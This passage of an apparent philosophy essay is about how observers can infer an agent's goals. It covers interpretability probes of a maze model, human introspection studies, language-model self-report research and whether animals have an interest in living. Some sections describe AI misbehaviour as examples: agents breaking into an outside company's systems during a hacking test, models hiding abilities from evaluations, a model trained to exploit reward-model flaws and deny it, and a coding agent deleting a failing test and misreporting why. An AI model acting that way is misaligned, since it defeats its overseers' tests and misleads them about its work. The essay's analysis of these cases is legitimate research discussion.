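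This figure calls for caution, partly because two of the four possible moves in an open space are often equally good, so a wrong move has a fair chance of looking right on any slightly different map. The real map also accounted for the model's moves at least as well as the recovered one for every size of maze. The researchers think this is because they forced the probe to choose a single position each for the model and the goal when the network's information was imprecise. When they let the probe name several positions, the recovered maps accounted for more moves than the real ones, but allowing several guesses also gives any move more chances to fit.

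Another set of probes was designed to recover the model's plan. After the model had finished reasoning, they predicted its next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Before it reasoned, they were right only 41.5% of the time, but they were slightly better at predicting longer sequences than they were after it reasoned. They predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.1% expected by chance. Some information about later moves was therefore present before the model had written anything down.

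A model can contain information without using it. To test whether the model used the map their probes had recovered, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the network's internal activity with activity from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. When they did this in one layer, at the places where the probes had read the map, the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and then only at certain points in the text. The researchers therefore don't claim to have shown that the recovered map guides the model.

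Locating the goal square with a probe also doesn't show that the model represents the goal of reaching it. A burglar and a security guard may both know where the safe is but have different goals. To support the claim that the model represents its goal, researchers would need to find a state that pushes it towards the square and that changes if they tell it to stay away. The plans are closer to such a state than the map is, because they are about what the model will do.

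Friedman and Duede argue more generally that probes can't settle what a model believes or wants. Their main example uses Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent and act on this in court, whatever she privately thinks. A probe that found "innocent" in her head would not show whether she believes it or only accepts it. To find out, we would have to see what she says when the stakes or the evidence change. Probe results also depend on the categories the researcher chooses. Probes of the Othello model gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled squares by colour or by which player they belonged to.

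Arghal and colleagues think behavioural evidence needs to be supported by probes, while Friedman and Duede think evidence from probes needs to be supported by behaviour. Both can be right. In the maze, the model's moves gave the researchers reason to think it was trying to reach the square, and the probes gave them reason to treat some of its wrong turns as mistakes about where things were.

### Unwilling or unable

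It is also hard to tell whether a model that fails at a task lacked the necessary abilities or didn't use them. Either could explain why a model asked to check ten files stops after three. Tom Everitt and colleagues try to separate these explanations in "Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" (2025). They first test a model on the separate parts of a task to find out what it can do, then compare its performance on the whole task with what it could achieve if it fully used those abilities.

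Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks of unknown height. Each measurement is unreliable, so the model needs to measure each block several times. Separate tests show that it can measure a block, take an average and stack two blocks. If it measures each block only once and builds a poor tower, inability is a less likely explanation. A weaker model that can't take averages might build an equally poor tower while doing its best. By this standard, the weaker model is more directed at the goal than the first.

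Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They found that a model's score was fairly consistent across tasks and did not just measure how well it performed. Most models did not fully use their abilities, and prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference.

The measure depends on separate tests of each step in the task. A model might manage every step separately but lose track when combining them, which would be another kind of inability. It might also hide an ability in the tests, which would make its poor performance on the whole task look like a lack of ability. The scores also measure only how far a model is directed at the goal the researchers set, so a model with a low score may be directed at a different goal or at none.

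### Stealing the answers or studying the scorer

When an agent does put its effort into something else, an observer still has to work out what its goal is. Suppose several hundred agents are taking a test of their hacking skills. Instead of doing the exercises, they break into the systems of an outside company that stores files about the test.

An obvious explanation is that the agents break in to steal the answers. Another is that they want to find out how the test's scorer works. Either goal would explain the break-in, so the break-in is no evidence for one over the other. What the agents look for once inside is better evidence. An agent that wanted the answers should take them and stop, while one that wanted to understand the scorer should pass over the answers and look for the scoring rules.

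The text that agents write while working, or send to each other, may reveal a purpose that their actions leave unclear, but it is evidence only if it reflects what causes their behavior. Investigators should also hesitate to attribute a single motive to the whole group, since several hundred separate runs are unlikely to have all joined in for exactly the same reason.

Agents may also want to understand the scorer in order to get a higher score. Stealing the answers would serve the same goal, so the two explanations would differ only in how the agents meant to reach it. Researchers could compare the explanations by repeating the test in a sealed copy of the same environment and telling the agents exactly how the scorer works, but not the answers. If far fewer of them then tried to break in, the first group was probably looking for the scorer's rules.

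## How much does an agent's own report add?

The woman who saw her neighbour leave with an umbrella on a clear morning could have asked him what it was for. If he had said he was returning it to a friend, she would probably have believed him, and asking how he knew would have been odd. If he had added that the friend was at home, she could reasonably have asked what made him think so. The first statement is about his own mind, and philosophers call the presumption that such statements are true first-person authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* lists it among several ways in which knowledge of one's own mind may differ from other knowledge. How much weight an observer should give a report depends on where this authority comes from and how far it extends.

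### Knowing what one is doing without looking

Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing "without observation". When Lucina hails a taxi, she knows what she is doing without having to watch her arm go up and work out what it is for, as a passer-by must.

In *Intention*, Anscombe describes a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should put the margarine back. A statement of what one is trying to do, like the shopper's list, sets a standard for the action to meet, so the speaker doesn't need the kind of evidence the detective needs.

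Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, defends this view but reports that many philosophers have thought it confused or false. One difficulty is that people can be wrong about what is happening. Davidson imagines a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies but doesn't know whether the tenth is legible. If it is, he has made ten copies intentionally without knowing it. *How We Know What We're Doing* proposes a more modest account, on which people infer what they are doing from what they intend. Lucina knows that she is hailing a taxi because she intends to hail one and has no reason to think her arm won't move. This is enough if we only want to know an agent's goal, because the man with the carbon paper can say that he is trying to make ten copies even if he makes only eight.

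Stating an intention can sometimes help form it. Suppose a friend asks Nora whether she is going to her cousin's wedding, which she hasn't thought about yet. She will consider the train fare and how fond she is of her cousin, rather than search her memory for an intention, and then say that she is going. Her answer is true because she made up her mind in giving it. In *Authority and Estrangement*, Richard Moran bases first-person authority on this ability to settle what one intends by deciding what to do. On his account, as *Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency* summarises it, such knowledge is immediate and doesn't rest on evidence. *First-Personal Self-Knowledge* also questions whether people discover their own attitudes by any procedure, because a person might fail to carry it out.

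But saying that you intend something is not enough to make it an intention. A man may announce every evening that he will give up smoking tomorrow, and buy a packet every morning. Akeel Bilgrami has an unusual answer to such cases in *Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2006). He defends both transparency, the claim that people who have a belief or desire know that they have it, and authority, the claim that people who think they have one really do. He can defend authority because he counts only commitments as desires, and a commitment is something people accept criticism for failing to live up to. On this view, the smoker really is committed to giving up, though he also has a strong tendency to smoke. The man who telephones his sister when he is short of money may likewise be committed to caring how she is. His report would then be true, but anyone predicting his next call would still need to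 know whether he was short of money.

### Aims that watching can't reveal

People have intentions for the future as well as intentions in what they are doing now. A woman who plans to leave her job in the spring may behave all winter exactly like a colleague who plans to stay. Her behavior would then give an observer no evidence of her plan, but she can report it. She can also say what she would do if her employer offered her more money, or that she thought of leaving last year and decided against it.

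A report can also separate goals that always occur together. An observer watching a dog go to its bowl cannot tell whether it wants the food or the smell until she moves one of them. A man who stops outside a bakery every morning can tell her, without any such experiment, that he likes the smell and never eats bread.

A report is still behaviour, however, so the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised applies to it too. An honest man who likes the smell and a liar who comes for the bread could say the same words, so the listener has to assume that the speaker is sincere and in a position to know. For everyday plans, this seems about as safe as assuming that a hungry dog wants food, but psychologists have found it much less safe for other questions about the mind.

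### Four identical pairs of stockings

In "Telling More Than We Can Know", Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a supposed consumer survey in a shop that asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it might have mattered when asked directly.

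They also cite a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier in which people had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart to reach at once. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. When asked how they got the idea, most said things like "It just dawned on me", and one psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Even those people may not have remembered its effect, because when Maier showed others a useless hint before swinging the cord, they all credited the useless hint.

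Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their choices by looking for a plausible cause, much as a stranger would. The quality of the fabric seems a plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings, but the pair's position on the right does not. This would also explain why people are often correct. Someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will give the right reason, but so would anyone who saw the blow. Nisbett and Wilson therefore count an accurate report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows the situation and what the person did.

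Their experiments can't show how often people are mistaken in ordinary life because, as they admit, they chose situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. They also admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports, which suggests that the influences were hard for anyone to spot.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In the stocking study, an experimenter could see the effect of position only by comparing many people. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving a false account. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked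 why the person had chosen it.

People noticed at once in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including those who later said they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. People who had unlimited time to choose noticed more often than those who had two or five seconds, but whether the two faces looked alike made no difference.

People gave reasons for the swapped faces that were as detailed, confident and emotional as their reasons for faces they had chosen. Some of these reasons cannot have been true. For example, a person who had picked a blonde woman might say that he chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards confirmed that people had missed the swap and weren't just embarrassed to mention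 it.

People do sometimes know what they have chosen, and most would notice if they ordered a beer and received milk. The choice of a face had no consequences, and most participants had no reason to remember it. They were trying to pick the more attractive woman and could have said so throughout. Johansson and colleagues suggest that the participants' intentions were less detailed than we tend to assume. If so, an agent asked for a very precise account of its goal may invent one on the spot.

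### Choosing between homes to rent

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested people on choices closer to everyday life. In one study, people made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine features, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Afterwards, the researchers asked how much each feature had mattered. They also calculated this from the choices alone, by finding the weights that best predicted what each person had picked. Someone who kept accepting a bad kitchen to get less traffic would get a high weight for traffic and a low one for kitchens.

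The two sets of weights had an average correlation of 0.80 across the people in the study. The average was 0.86 when each person saw different pairs of homes, and 0.57 when people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. In the studies of homes, around half of the people used only one feature, which is easy to report. Leaving out people who used only one feature lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

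Morris and colleagues then applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed observers all of one participant's choices and paid them for guessing that participant's weights accurately. On average, the observers' guesses correlated with the participant's weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The participants themselves did considerably better without being paid for accuracy, so they were not just inferring their weights from their choices or from common sense. They may have known other things about themselves, such as always having hated small rooms, but people with more experience of choosing homes were no more accurate, which counts against this explanation.

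The result surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

These conditions favoured accurate reports, since a table listed every feature and people were told to pay attention to how they chose. People were also less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with one in six by chance. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how well people thought they understood themselves did not predict it. An observer therefore can't rely on a person's account just because that person is sure of it.

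### Reporting a goal and reporting a cause

"Why did you choose that pair?" can be a question about the chooser's goal or about what caused the choice. A woman in the stocking study could answer the question about her goal, because she had to keep in mind that she was looking for the best pair in order to carry out the task. But she didn't need to know that the order of the stockings affected her. To find that out, she would have to know what she would have picked if they had been rearranged, and she couldn't learn that from a single choice. The researchers knew about the effect only because they had watched 52 people choose.

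Maier's participants also knew that they were trying to tie two cords together, but they were mistaken about what had given them the idea of a pendulum. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people know more than observers do about their own plans and evaluations, and deny only that people can observe the processes that produce them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study doesn't even show that people can't observe these processes, because it tested whether they knew the psychological causes of their decision, which are different from the process of deciding.

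The weights in Morris and colleagues' study are both causes and something like goals. People who say the kitchen mattered a lot are saying what influenced their choice and also what they were looking for. A stocking's position on the right, by contrast, can influence a choice without being something the shopper is looking for. This difference may be part of why people reported the weights so well.

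The man who calls his sister may be confusing the two questions. Perhaps an unpaid bill makes him think of his family, and he calls because he wants to hear how she is. In that case his shortage of money causes the call, but getting money isn't its purpose, and his report of his goal is correct even if he never mentions the bill. But he hangs up soon after she agrees to a loan, which is evidence against his report because a bill that merely reminded him of her would not explain it.

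### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in and meets two men who are looking for runaways. When they ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck tells them the man is white. Afterwards he reproaches himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

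In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly rejects Huck's explanation. Huck has seen that Jim hopes, worries and misses his family as anyone else would. She thinks Huck can't hand Jim over because he has come to see Jim as a person, although he never concludes that slavery is wrong. If she is right, Huck acts for a good moral reason that he doesn't recognise as one. He is like the villager who spread his risks without the concept of variance, except that Huck would angrily reject this account of his motives.

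Arpaly can accept some of what Huck says about himself. He knows he is trying to keep the men away from Jim, since he lies to them for that purpose, and he sincerely believes he is doing wrong. She disagrees with him about why he protects Jim.

Huck's own explanation, weakness, fits the meeting with the two men, when he had only a moment to decide. It doesn't fit his later decision to write to Miss Watson telling her where Jim is and then tear up the letter, expecting to go to hell for it, because sending the letter would have been easier. Loyalty is a better rival to Arpaly's reading, because Huck mostly remembers Jim's kindness to him before he tears up the letter. An observer could distinguish the two by seeing whether Huck would protect a runaway he had only just met. Either way, Arpaly has reason to reject Huck's own account, because another explanation accounts for more of what he does.

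### What training teaches a language model to say

People's reports about their goals deserve some trust because people use the same goals to guide what they do. A language model may have learned to report goals separately from whatever guides its behaviour. It has learned from a lot of text in which people describe their wants, and later training often rewards particular ways of talking about itself, such as saying that it enjoys helping or that it has no desires.

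An agent's report is evidence about its goals only to the extent that the agent would have said something different if its goals were different. Suppose an observer thinks a chatbot is equally likely to prefer easy questions or not. If training has led the chatbot to deny having preferences 98% of the time in either case, then by Bayes' rule its denial leaves the probability that it has the preference at 0.50. If instead a chatbot with the preference would deny it 30% of the time, and one without it 90% of the time, a denial lowers that probability to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.90), or 0.25.

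Researchers can test this more directly with language models than with people, because they can give a model a preference and see whether its reports change. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of either risky or cautious choices, without describing the choices that way. When asked about themselves, the models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to more complicated preferences.

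Researchers invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat. Each character weighed five features, and the weights were random numbers between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character, but never told them the weights. They then had the models make new choices as each character and calculated the weights behind these choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how much weight they were giving each feature.

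The reported weights correlated with the revealed ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The models could not have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because those were in other conversations. They could not have relied on common sense either, because the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01 when versions of the models that had not learned the characters' preferences answered the same questions.

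Training the models on correct reports for half of the characters also raised their correlations for the other half, to 0.74 and 0.75. Training on reports for all 100 improved their accuracy about new characters whose preferences the researchers had not chosen, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This last result is harder to interpret because the models' choices for new characters probably reflected ordinary human tastes, so common sense could have helped them describe the weights.

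Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose quiet flats for Macbeth might also make it more likely to say Macbeth cares about quiet, even if the statement doesn't depend on the choices. Similarly, a man from a fishing family might eat a lot of fish and say he likes it, because he grew up doing both. His statement would be accurate, but it might stay the same if his tastes changed.

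Felix Binder and colleagues looked for such a change in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict features of their own answers to questions. A model did this better than a different model trained on the same information about the first one's behaviour, so it passed a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. When the researchers changed how the model behaved, its predictions changed too. But the model may have worked out its answer internally and described the result. A person can predict that she will say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France without knowing anything about how her memory works.

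### Planting a thought

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's report depends on what is happening inside it at the time. He recorded the pattern of network activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. In the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It did so before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

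Some of the reports also included details that may have had no basis. The model described one injected thought as "overly intense", but Lindsey suspects that the wording of the question prompted this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test in which the model is told that half of the trials contain no injected thought. The test separately measures whether the model detects a thought and whether it names the right one. This would reveal a model that always claimed to notice something.

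Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the swapped faces. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. But if he also added the pattern for bread to the network's activity at a point before the word, the model was more likely to say it had intended the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer apparently depended partly on its earlier internal activity, as an honest answer should. The experiment also shows that someone with access to the network can make a model claim an intention it never had.

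### A model trained to hide its objective

A model's reports are least useful when training has taught it to conceal something. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues built such a model. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. For example, according to these documents, reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, whether or not it suited the dish. The researchers then trained the model to exploit many of these supposed flaws and to avoid admitting that it did so.

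The model also exploited flaws it had read about but never practised exploiting. That is good evidence that it had learned something more general than a list of habits. The best description of its goal was getting high scores from reward models, although it denied this when people asked.

Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three discovered it using the model's training data, internal activity and behaviour. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. The researchers had trained the model to keep the objective secret when it wrote as the assistant, but it often revealed the objective when they had it write the user's side of a conversation. Its denials showed what it had learned to say as the assistant.

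### Comparing what models say with what they choose

Usually nobody has planted a known goal in the model, so researchers can only compare its reports with its behaviour. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung asked models which topics they preferred, then let them move around a virtual environment and choose between alternatives. They also varied the costs and rewards of the choices, since a preference that disappears at the slightest cost can't explain much behaviour. They generally found robust correlations between the models' stated preferences and their choices.

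The models were less consistent when they answered a questionnaire about their well-being. Small changes to the prompts generally changed their answers, though not just at random, and some patterns remained. If a person's answers about her life depended on such details, we would not consider them reliable.

In its 2025 welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that the model avoided harmful tasks when asked to choose between tasks. In simulated conversations that it could end, the model tended to end those in which users persistently asked for harmful content. This behavior is better evidence than a statement that it dislikes such requests, because it shows what the model does when it has a choice.

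Agreement between a model's reports and its choices makes it less likely that the reports are empty phrases, but it doesn't show that the reports draw on the model's preferences. Anthropic trains its models both to refuse harmful requests and to describe themselves as caring about harm, so the same training could explain both the choices and the reports. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the model's choices, but it does matter if later training changes only the choices or only the reports.

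### When report and behaviour conflict

The observer should first ask what the report is about. If the neighbour says he is returning the umbrella, he is describing a plan he is carrying out, and she should believe him unless she has a particular reason not to. If he says the weather forecast didn't affect his mood when he agreed to go, he is making a claim about causes, and a psychologist who has studied a hundred people may know better than he does. The observer should also consider whether the speaker would have given the same answer whatever his goal was. A man who is borrowing money from his sister has an obvious reason to say he rings her for pleasure. If he admitted that he rings her for the money, that would be much better evidence, since few people would say this if it weren't true.

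The sister can then look for a situation in which her brother's report and her own interpretation predict different behavior. She could pay him enough each month to cover his bills. If he calls to hear how she is, he should keep calling, but if he stops, he was probably calling for the money. He might also call less often but talk for longer, in which case he had both goals and mentioned only the more flattering one.

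An observer may find it helpful to tell the agent what she has noticed. A brother, for example, might look at a list of his calls and agree that they tend to come after he is overdrawn. But his agreement would be weaker evidence than the calls themselves, because people will defend a choice they never made if they are handed the photograph they rejected and told they chose it. Language models also tend to go along with suggestions, so a chatbot's agreement that it has a sinister motive is weak evidence if the observer proposed the motive.

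An observer can often check an AI agent's report by repeating the situation with one detail changed. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test and says it did so because the test was out of date. The observer can give it the same task with a test that is clearly current and just as hard to pass. If the agent leaves that test in place and tries to fix the code, the observer has some reason to accept its explanation. If it deletes that test too, and again says the test was out of date, the observer should infer its goal from the deletions rather than from its explanation.

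## Do goals an agent cannot represent give it interests?

An observer may be sure that a dog is trying to get out of the yard, or that a coding agent is trying to make a test pass, but unsure whether failure would be bad for the dog or the coding agent. Philosophers say that an agent has an interest in something if getting it would make the agent's life go better. This differs from having it as a goal, since a boy who tries to avoid eating his spinach may still have an interest in eating it. But many philosophers think that interests depend on desires. If so, it matters whether an agent can desire something it cannot think about.

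Almost every animal does things that keep it alive, but few besides humans seem able to think about their own deaths. If death is bad only for those who want to live, and wanting to live requires thinking of oneself as alive in the future, then killing a cow painlessly may do it no harm.

### Wanting to go on existing

Michael Tooley gave a well-known argument of this kind in "Abortion and Infanticide" (1972). He thinks that having a right to something means, roughly, that other people have a duty not to take it from you if you want it. A creature that can't want a thing therefore can't have a right to it. Tooley also thinks the right to life protects the continued existence of a subject of experiences, not just a working body. If someone wiped a man's brain and gave it new memories and a new personality, the body would survive but the man would be gone. Tooley argues that a creature can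 want to continue existing as a subject of experiences only if it has the concept of a self that lasts through time and believes that it is such a self. In his view, newborn babies and kittens lack this concept and so have no right to life, although they can have a right not to be tortured because they can want a pain to stop.

People who are asleep or in despair are a difficulty, since they may not want to live at the moment. Tooley answers that killing someone still violates their right to life if they would want to live were they not unconscious, emotionally disturbed or conditioned to think otherwise. This answer is sensible, but it means a right can depend on more than what someone has in mind at the time.

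The argument also needs the premise that an animal cannot want something it has no concept of. Fido, who wants a bone but has no concept of one, is a counterexample if, as Bermúdez proposes, we can tell what he wants from what would end his digging. But Fido can find a bone, chew it and lose interest in it, whereas it is much harder to say what an animal would do if it wanted to go on existing rather than to have food, company or an end to its fear.

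Peter Singer argues that beings who understand that they exist over time can have preferences about their futures, so other things being equal it is worse to kill them than to kill beings who lack this understanding. *Animals, mental time travel and the harm of death* (2026) reports that Singer accepts that many animals may have such preferences, but thinks they probably have fewer and weaker ones than people do. The less an animal thinks ahead, the easier it becomes to defend slaughter. *Bovine Prospection, the Mesocorticolimbic Pathways, and Neuroethics* (Comstock, 2019) describes a common defence on which a cow matters only because it can feel pleasure, so replacing it with another contented cow makes up for its death.

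### Desires that give a reason to live

Ruth Cigman and Christopher Belshaw make a related claim about harm. Both rely on Bernard Williams's 1973 idea of a categorical desire, which is a desire that isn't conditional on being alive and so can give someone a reason to stay alive. Bradley's *Is Death Bad for a Cow?* illustrates the idea with a bedridden woman who is tired of living. She wants painkillers only if she is still going to be alive, so this conditional desire gives her no reason to live. If she also wanted to finish a novel, she would have a reason.

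Cigman holds that nobody can have a categorical desire without understanding death. The agent must either see death as closing a possible future forever, or grasp that idea and reject it because she believes in an afterlife. Bradley replies that things can be bad for those who don't understand why, as lead in drinking water is bad for a toddler who has never heard of lead. He also finds it odd that a false belief could make the difference. If there is no afterlife, a woman who is sure of one is wrong about what death is, yet by Cigman's standard her death can be bad for her because she considered the truth and rejected it.

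Belshaw sets a less demanding standard, allowing that a dog may want its master to come home and take it for a walk, which is a desire about the future. But he thinks this gives the dog no reason to go on living, because animals "take no stance regarding their own futures" (quoted in Bower and Fischer 2017, *Categorical Desires and the Badness of Animal Death*). Critics object that his view makes death harmless to babies. Belshaw accepts this and says it isn't bad, in the way that matters, for a baby to die, even if the baby would have had a good life and come to value it.

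That is consistent, but hard to accept. If a cheap antibiotic would save an orphaned newborn, most people would want to give it for the baby's own sake, but Belshaw has to find the reason elsewhere, such as in the staff's feelings. *Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views* objects that such views also have a strange implication for adults, which is that when someone has died a bad death, it isn't bad for her if nobody resuscitates her.

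### The cow that jumped the fence

The animal rights group PETA tells of a cow that jumped a fence on the way to slaughter, ran a long way and ended up in a sanctuary. Bradley thinks it reasonable to explain the escape by saying that the cow wanted to live. That may be so, but other goals explain it at least as well. The cow may have wanted to get away from the noise, the smell of blood or the men pushing it. Any of these goals would have led it to jump the fence and so survive.

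An animal that wanted to survive, and not just to escape from frightening things, should also avoid deadly things that neither hurt nor frighten it, once it has had a chance to learn what they do. Dogs lick up antifreeze because it tastes sweet, but they can't know that it is poisonous, so they may still want to live. The cow's leap doesn't show that the cow wanted to live, because everything it fled was unpleasant in its own right.

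Bradley imagines that a cannonball kills a cow as it walks towards some grass it has seen. A bedridden woman who wants painkillers wants them only on condition that she is alive, but there is no reason to think the cow's desire for the grass has any such condition. Bradley therefore argues that death frustrates the cow's desire, even if the cow never wanted to live or thought about death.

A plan may depend on an agent's survival without including it. A man hurrying to catch the last post will fail if workmen have closed the road, even if he never thought about the road. His goal is to post the letter, and the state of the road matters to him only because of that goal. Being alive matters to a cow in the same way. An observer may mistake an animal's many smaller desires for a powerful desire to live, because nearly everything the animal does would fail if it died.

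A cow's frustrated wish for some grass seems too small to account for how bad its death might be. Bradley thinks most of the harm comes from losing a good future. On his view, death is bad for an individual if its life as a whole would have been better had it not died then. Cows feel pleasure and pain, so a cow whose future would have held more pleasure than pain loses something by dying. He also doubts that a victim must have any particular desire at the time of death to be harmed by it. If the woman who is tired of living would have found new things to care about within days, and would have got them, it seems bad for her to die today.

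David Velleman denies that a cow's good moments add up to a good life. He argues that nothing can be good for an individual in itself unless that individual is able to care about it, and a cow can't care about its life as a whole. Bradley replies by comparing a future in which people torture a cow until it dies with one in which it lives happily and freely. If a cow's moments don't add up to anything, neither future is better for the cow, and that can't be right. Perhaps a cow's life can't gain value from being a story of struggle and success, because the cow can't follow the story. But a class of happy children is good because each child is happy, even though the class itself cares about nothing. A cow's life may be good because of its moments in the same way.

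This reply seems right. It also means the cow's interest in living comes mainly from what it can enjoy and only partly from any goal an observer could attribute to it.

### Likes that last

Aaron Simmons takes a middle position, basing an animal's interest in living on what it already enjoys. A dog that loves chasing balls still loves it when the ball is in the cupboard, just as a woman still loves her children when she is asleep. Simmons treats such enjoyments as desires that the animal keeps over time and that become apparent when the chance arises. He thinks the loss of future pleasures isn't enough to explain the interest, because it is unclear why those pleasures have value for the animal now, or even whether the animal that would have enjoyed them is the same self.

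Tooley can't easily object, since he too relied on what sleeping people would want. But having a lasting desire is different from being likely to form one. Someone who has never tasted oysters, but would love them, doesn't want oysters now. The dog has chased balls before, fetches them unprompted and watches the cupboard, so its case is much closer to the mother's than to that of the person who has never tasted oysters. For an animal that merely enjoys whatever comes along, Simmons's account seems to add little to Bradley's.

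Bower and Fischer reach a similar conclusion through a theory of what desires are about. They favour theories on which a desire's content depends on its function, or on what would satisfy it, as in Bermúdez's treatment of Fido's bone. A desire's function is mostly to bring about something that hasn't happened yet, so an animal's desires can be about the future even if the animal has no concept of the future. They think anyone who doubts that animals' states have content could still accept a version of the argument on which those states are directed at things without describing them.

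Belshaw could agree that the dog's wish for a walk is about something later today and still deny that it gives the dog a reason to live. He would then have to explain what else a reason requires, without making it a matter of thinking about one's reasons. Using a desire's function to determine what it is about also carries a risk. If a bird's desires were about whatever they evolved to achieve, they might all be about having descendants, and it would be strange to pity a contented bird for having fewer descendants than it could have had. Bower and Fischer claim only that death can be bad for animals, and they argue for this partly by saying that it is better to be cautious when the evidence is uncertain.

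### Storing breakfast

Comstock thinks a cow he calls Betsy anticipates the grain she is waiting for, but he sees no evidence that she pictures herself as someone with a past and a future. In a video he describes, Betsy stands in a row of stalls, and a boy leaves a feed tub out of her reach. She unlatches her own stall with her horn, backs out, and reaches over her neighbours to unlatch the next two stalls with her tongue. She then takes the empty place and pulls the tub towards her.

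Her plan covers perhaps a minute, and she wants the grain the whole time. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, animals other than people can plan only for needs they have now, not for later ones such as tomorrow's hunger.

In "Planning for the future by western scrub-jays" (2007), Caroline Raby and colleagues tested whether jays plan for future needs. Each morning for six days, they shut the jays in one of two rooms, alternating between them. The birds always got breakfast in one room and never in the other. In the evenings they ate powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't hide. Then one evening the researchers gave them whole nuts, with a tray for hiding food in each room. The jays hid about three times as many in the room where they had gone without breakfast. They had never been able to store food there before, so earlier rewards for storing it can't explain their choice.

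The jays might have hidden more food in that room because they had come to associate it with hunger. In another experiment, they got breakfast in both rooms, but always peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. When the jays had both foods to hide, they tended to put peanuts in the kibble room and kibble in the peanut room. Hunger doesn't explain that, since they had eaten in both rooms.

Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis suggested that jays may tend to even out their supplies, hiding each food where there has been less of it. A bird with that tendency would behave as Raby's jays did without anticipating the morning. Piero Amodio and colleagues (2021) tested Eurasian jays in experiments where planning and evening out would lead to different patterns. The birds followed neither pattern and spread their food about equally between the places. Because these jays were a different species,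 the finding doesn't refute Raby's result, but it makes that result harder to rely on.

Sérgio Correia and colleagues (2007) found better evidence that scrub-jays can store food for a need they don't have yet. The birds ate their fill of one food before hiding supplies, and of another before retrieving them. They soon began to hide the food they were tired of, which they would want later.

Even on the most generous reading, the jay wants breakfast tomorrow but need not want to be alive tomorrow, although it must be alive to eat. On that reading, if it dies in the night, its plan fails, as the cow's does. If the jay only follows a rule for evening out supplies, it may have no desire about the morning that death would frustrate, but it still misses a breakfast it would have enjoyed.

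*Animals, mental time travel and the harm of death* warns against resting much on experiments like these. Researchers disagree so widely about whether any animal can imagine its future that nobody can confidently say which animals can. Attributing the ability to all doubtful species as a precaution would make us less sure that it supports desires about the future in each of them, because the more species have some form of it, the more those forms probably differ. The paper also argues that philosophers exaggerate how much people's plans depend on picturing the future, and so set a standard for animals that people often don't meet. For example, someone who buys milk on the way home usually hasn't imagined being at breakfast.

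### Being disposed to act and being attracted

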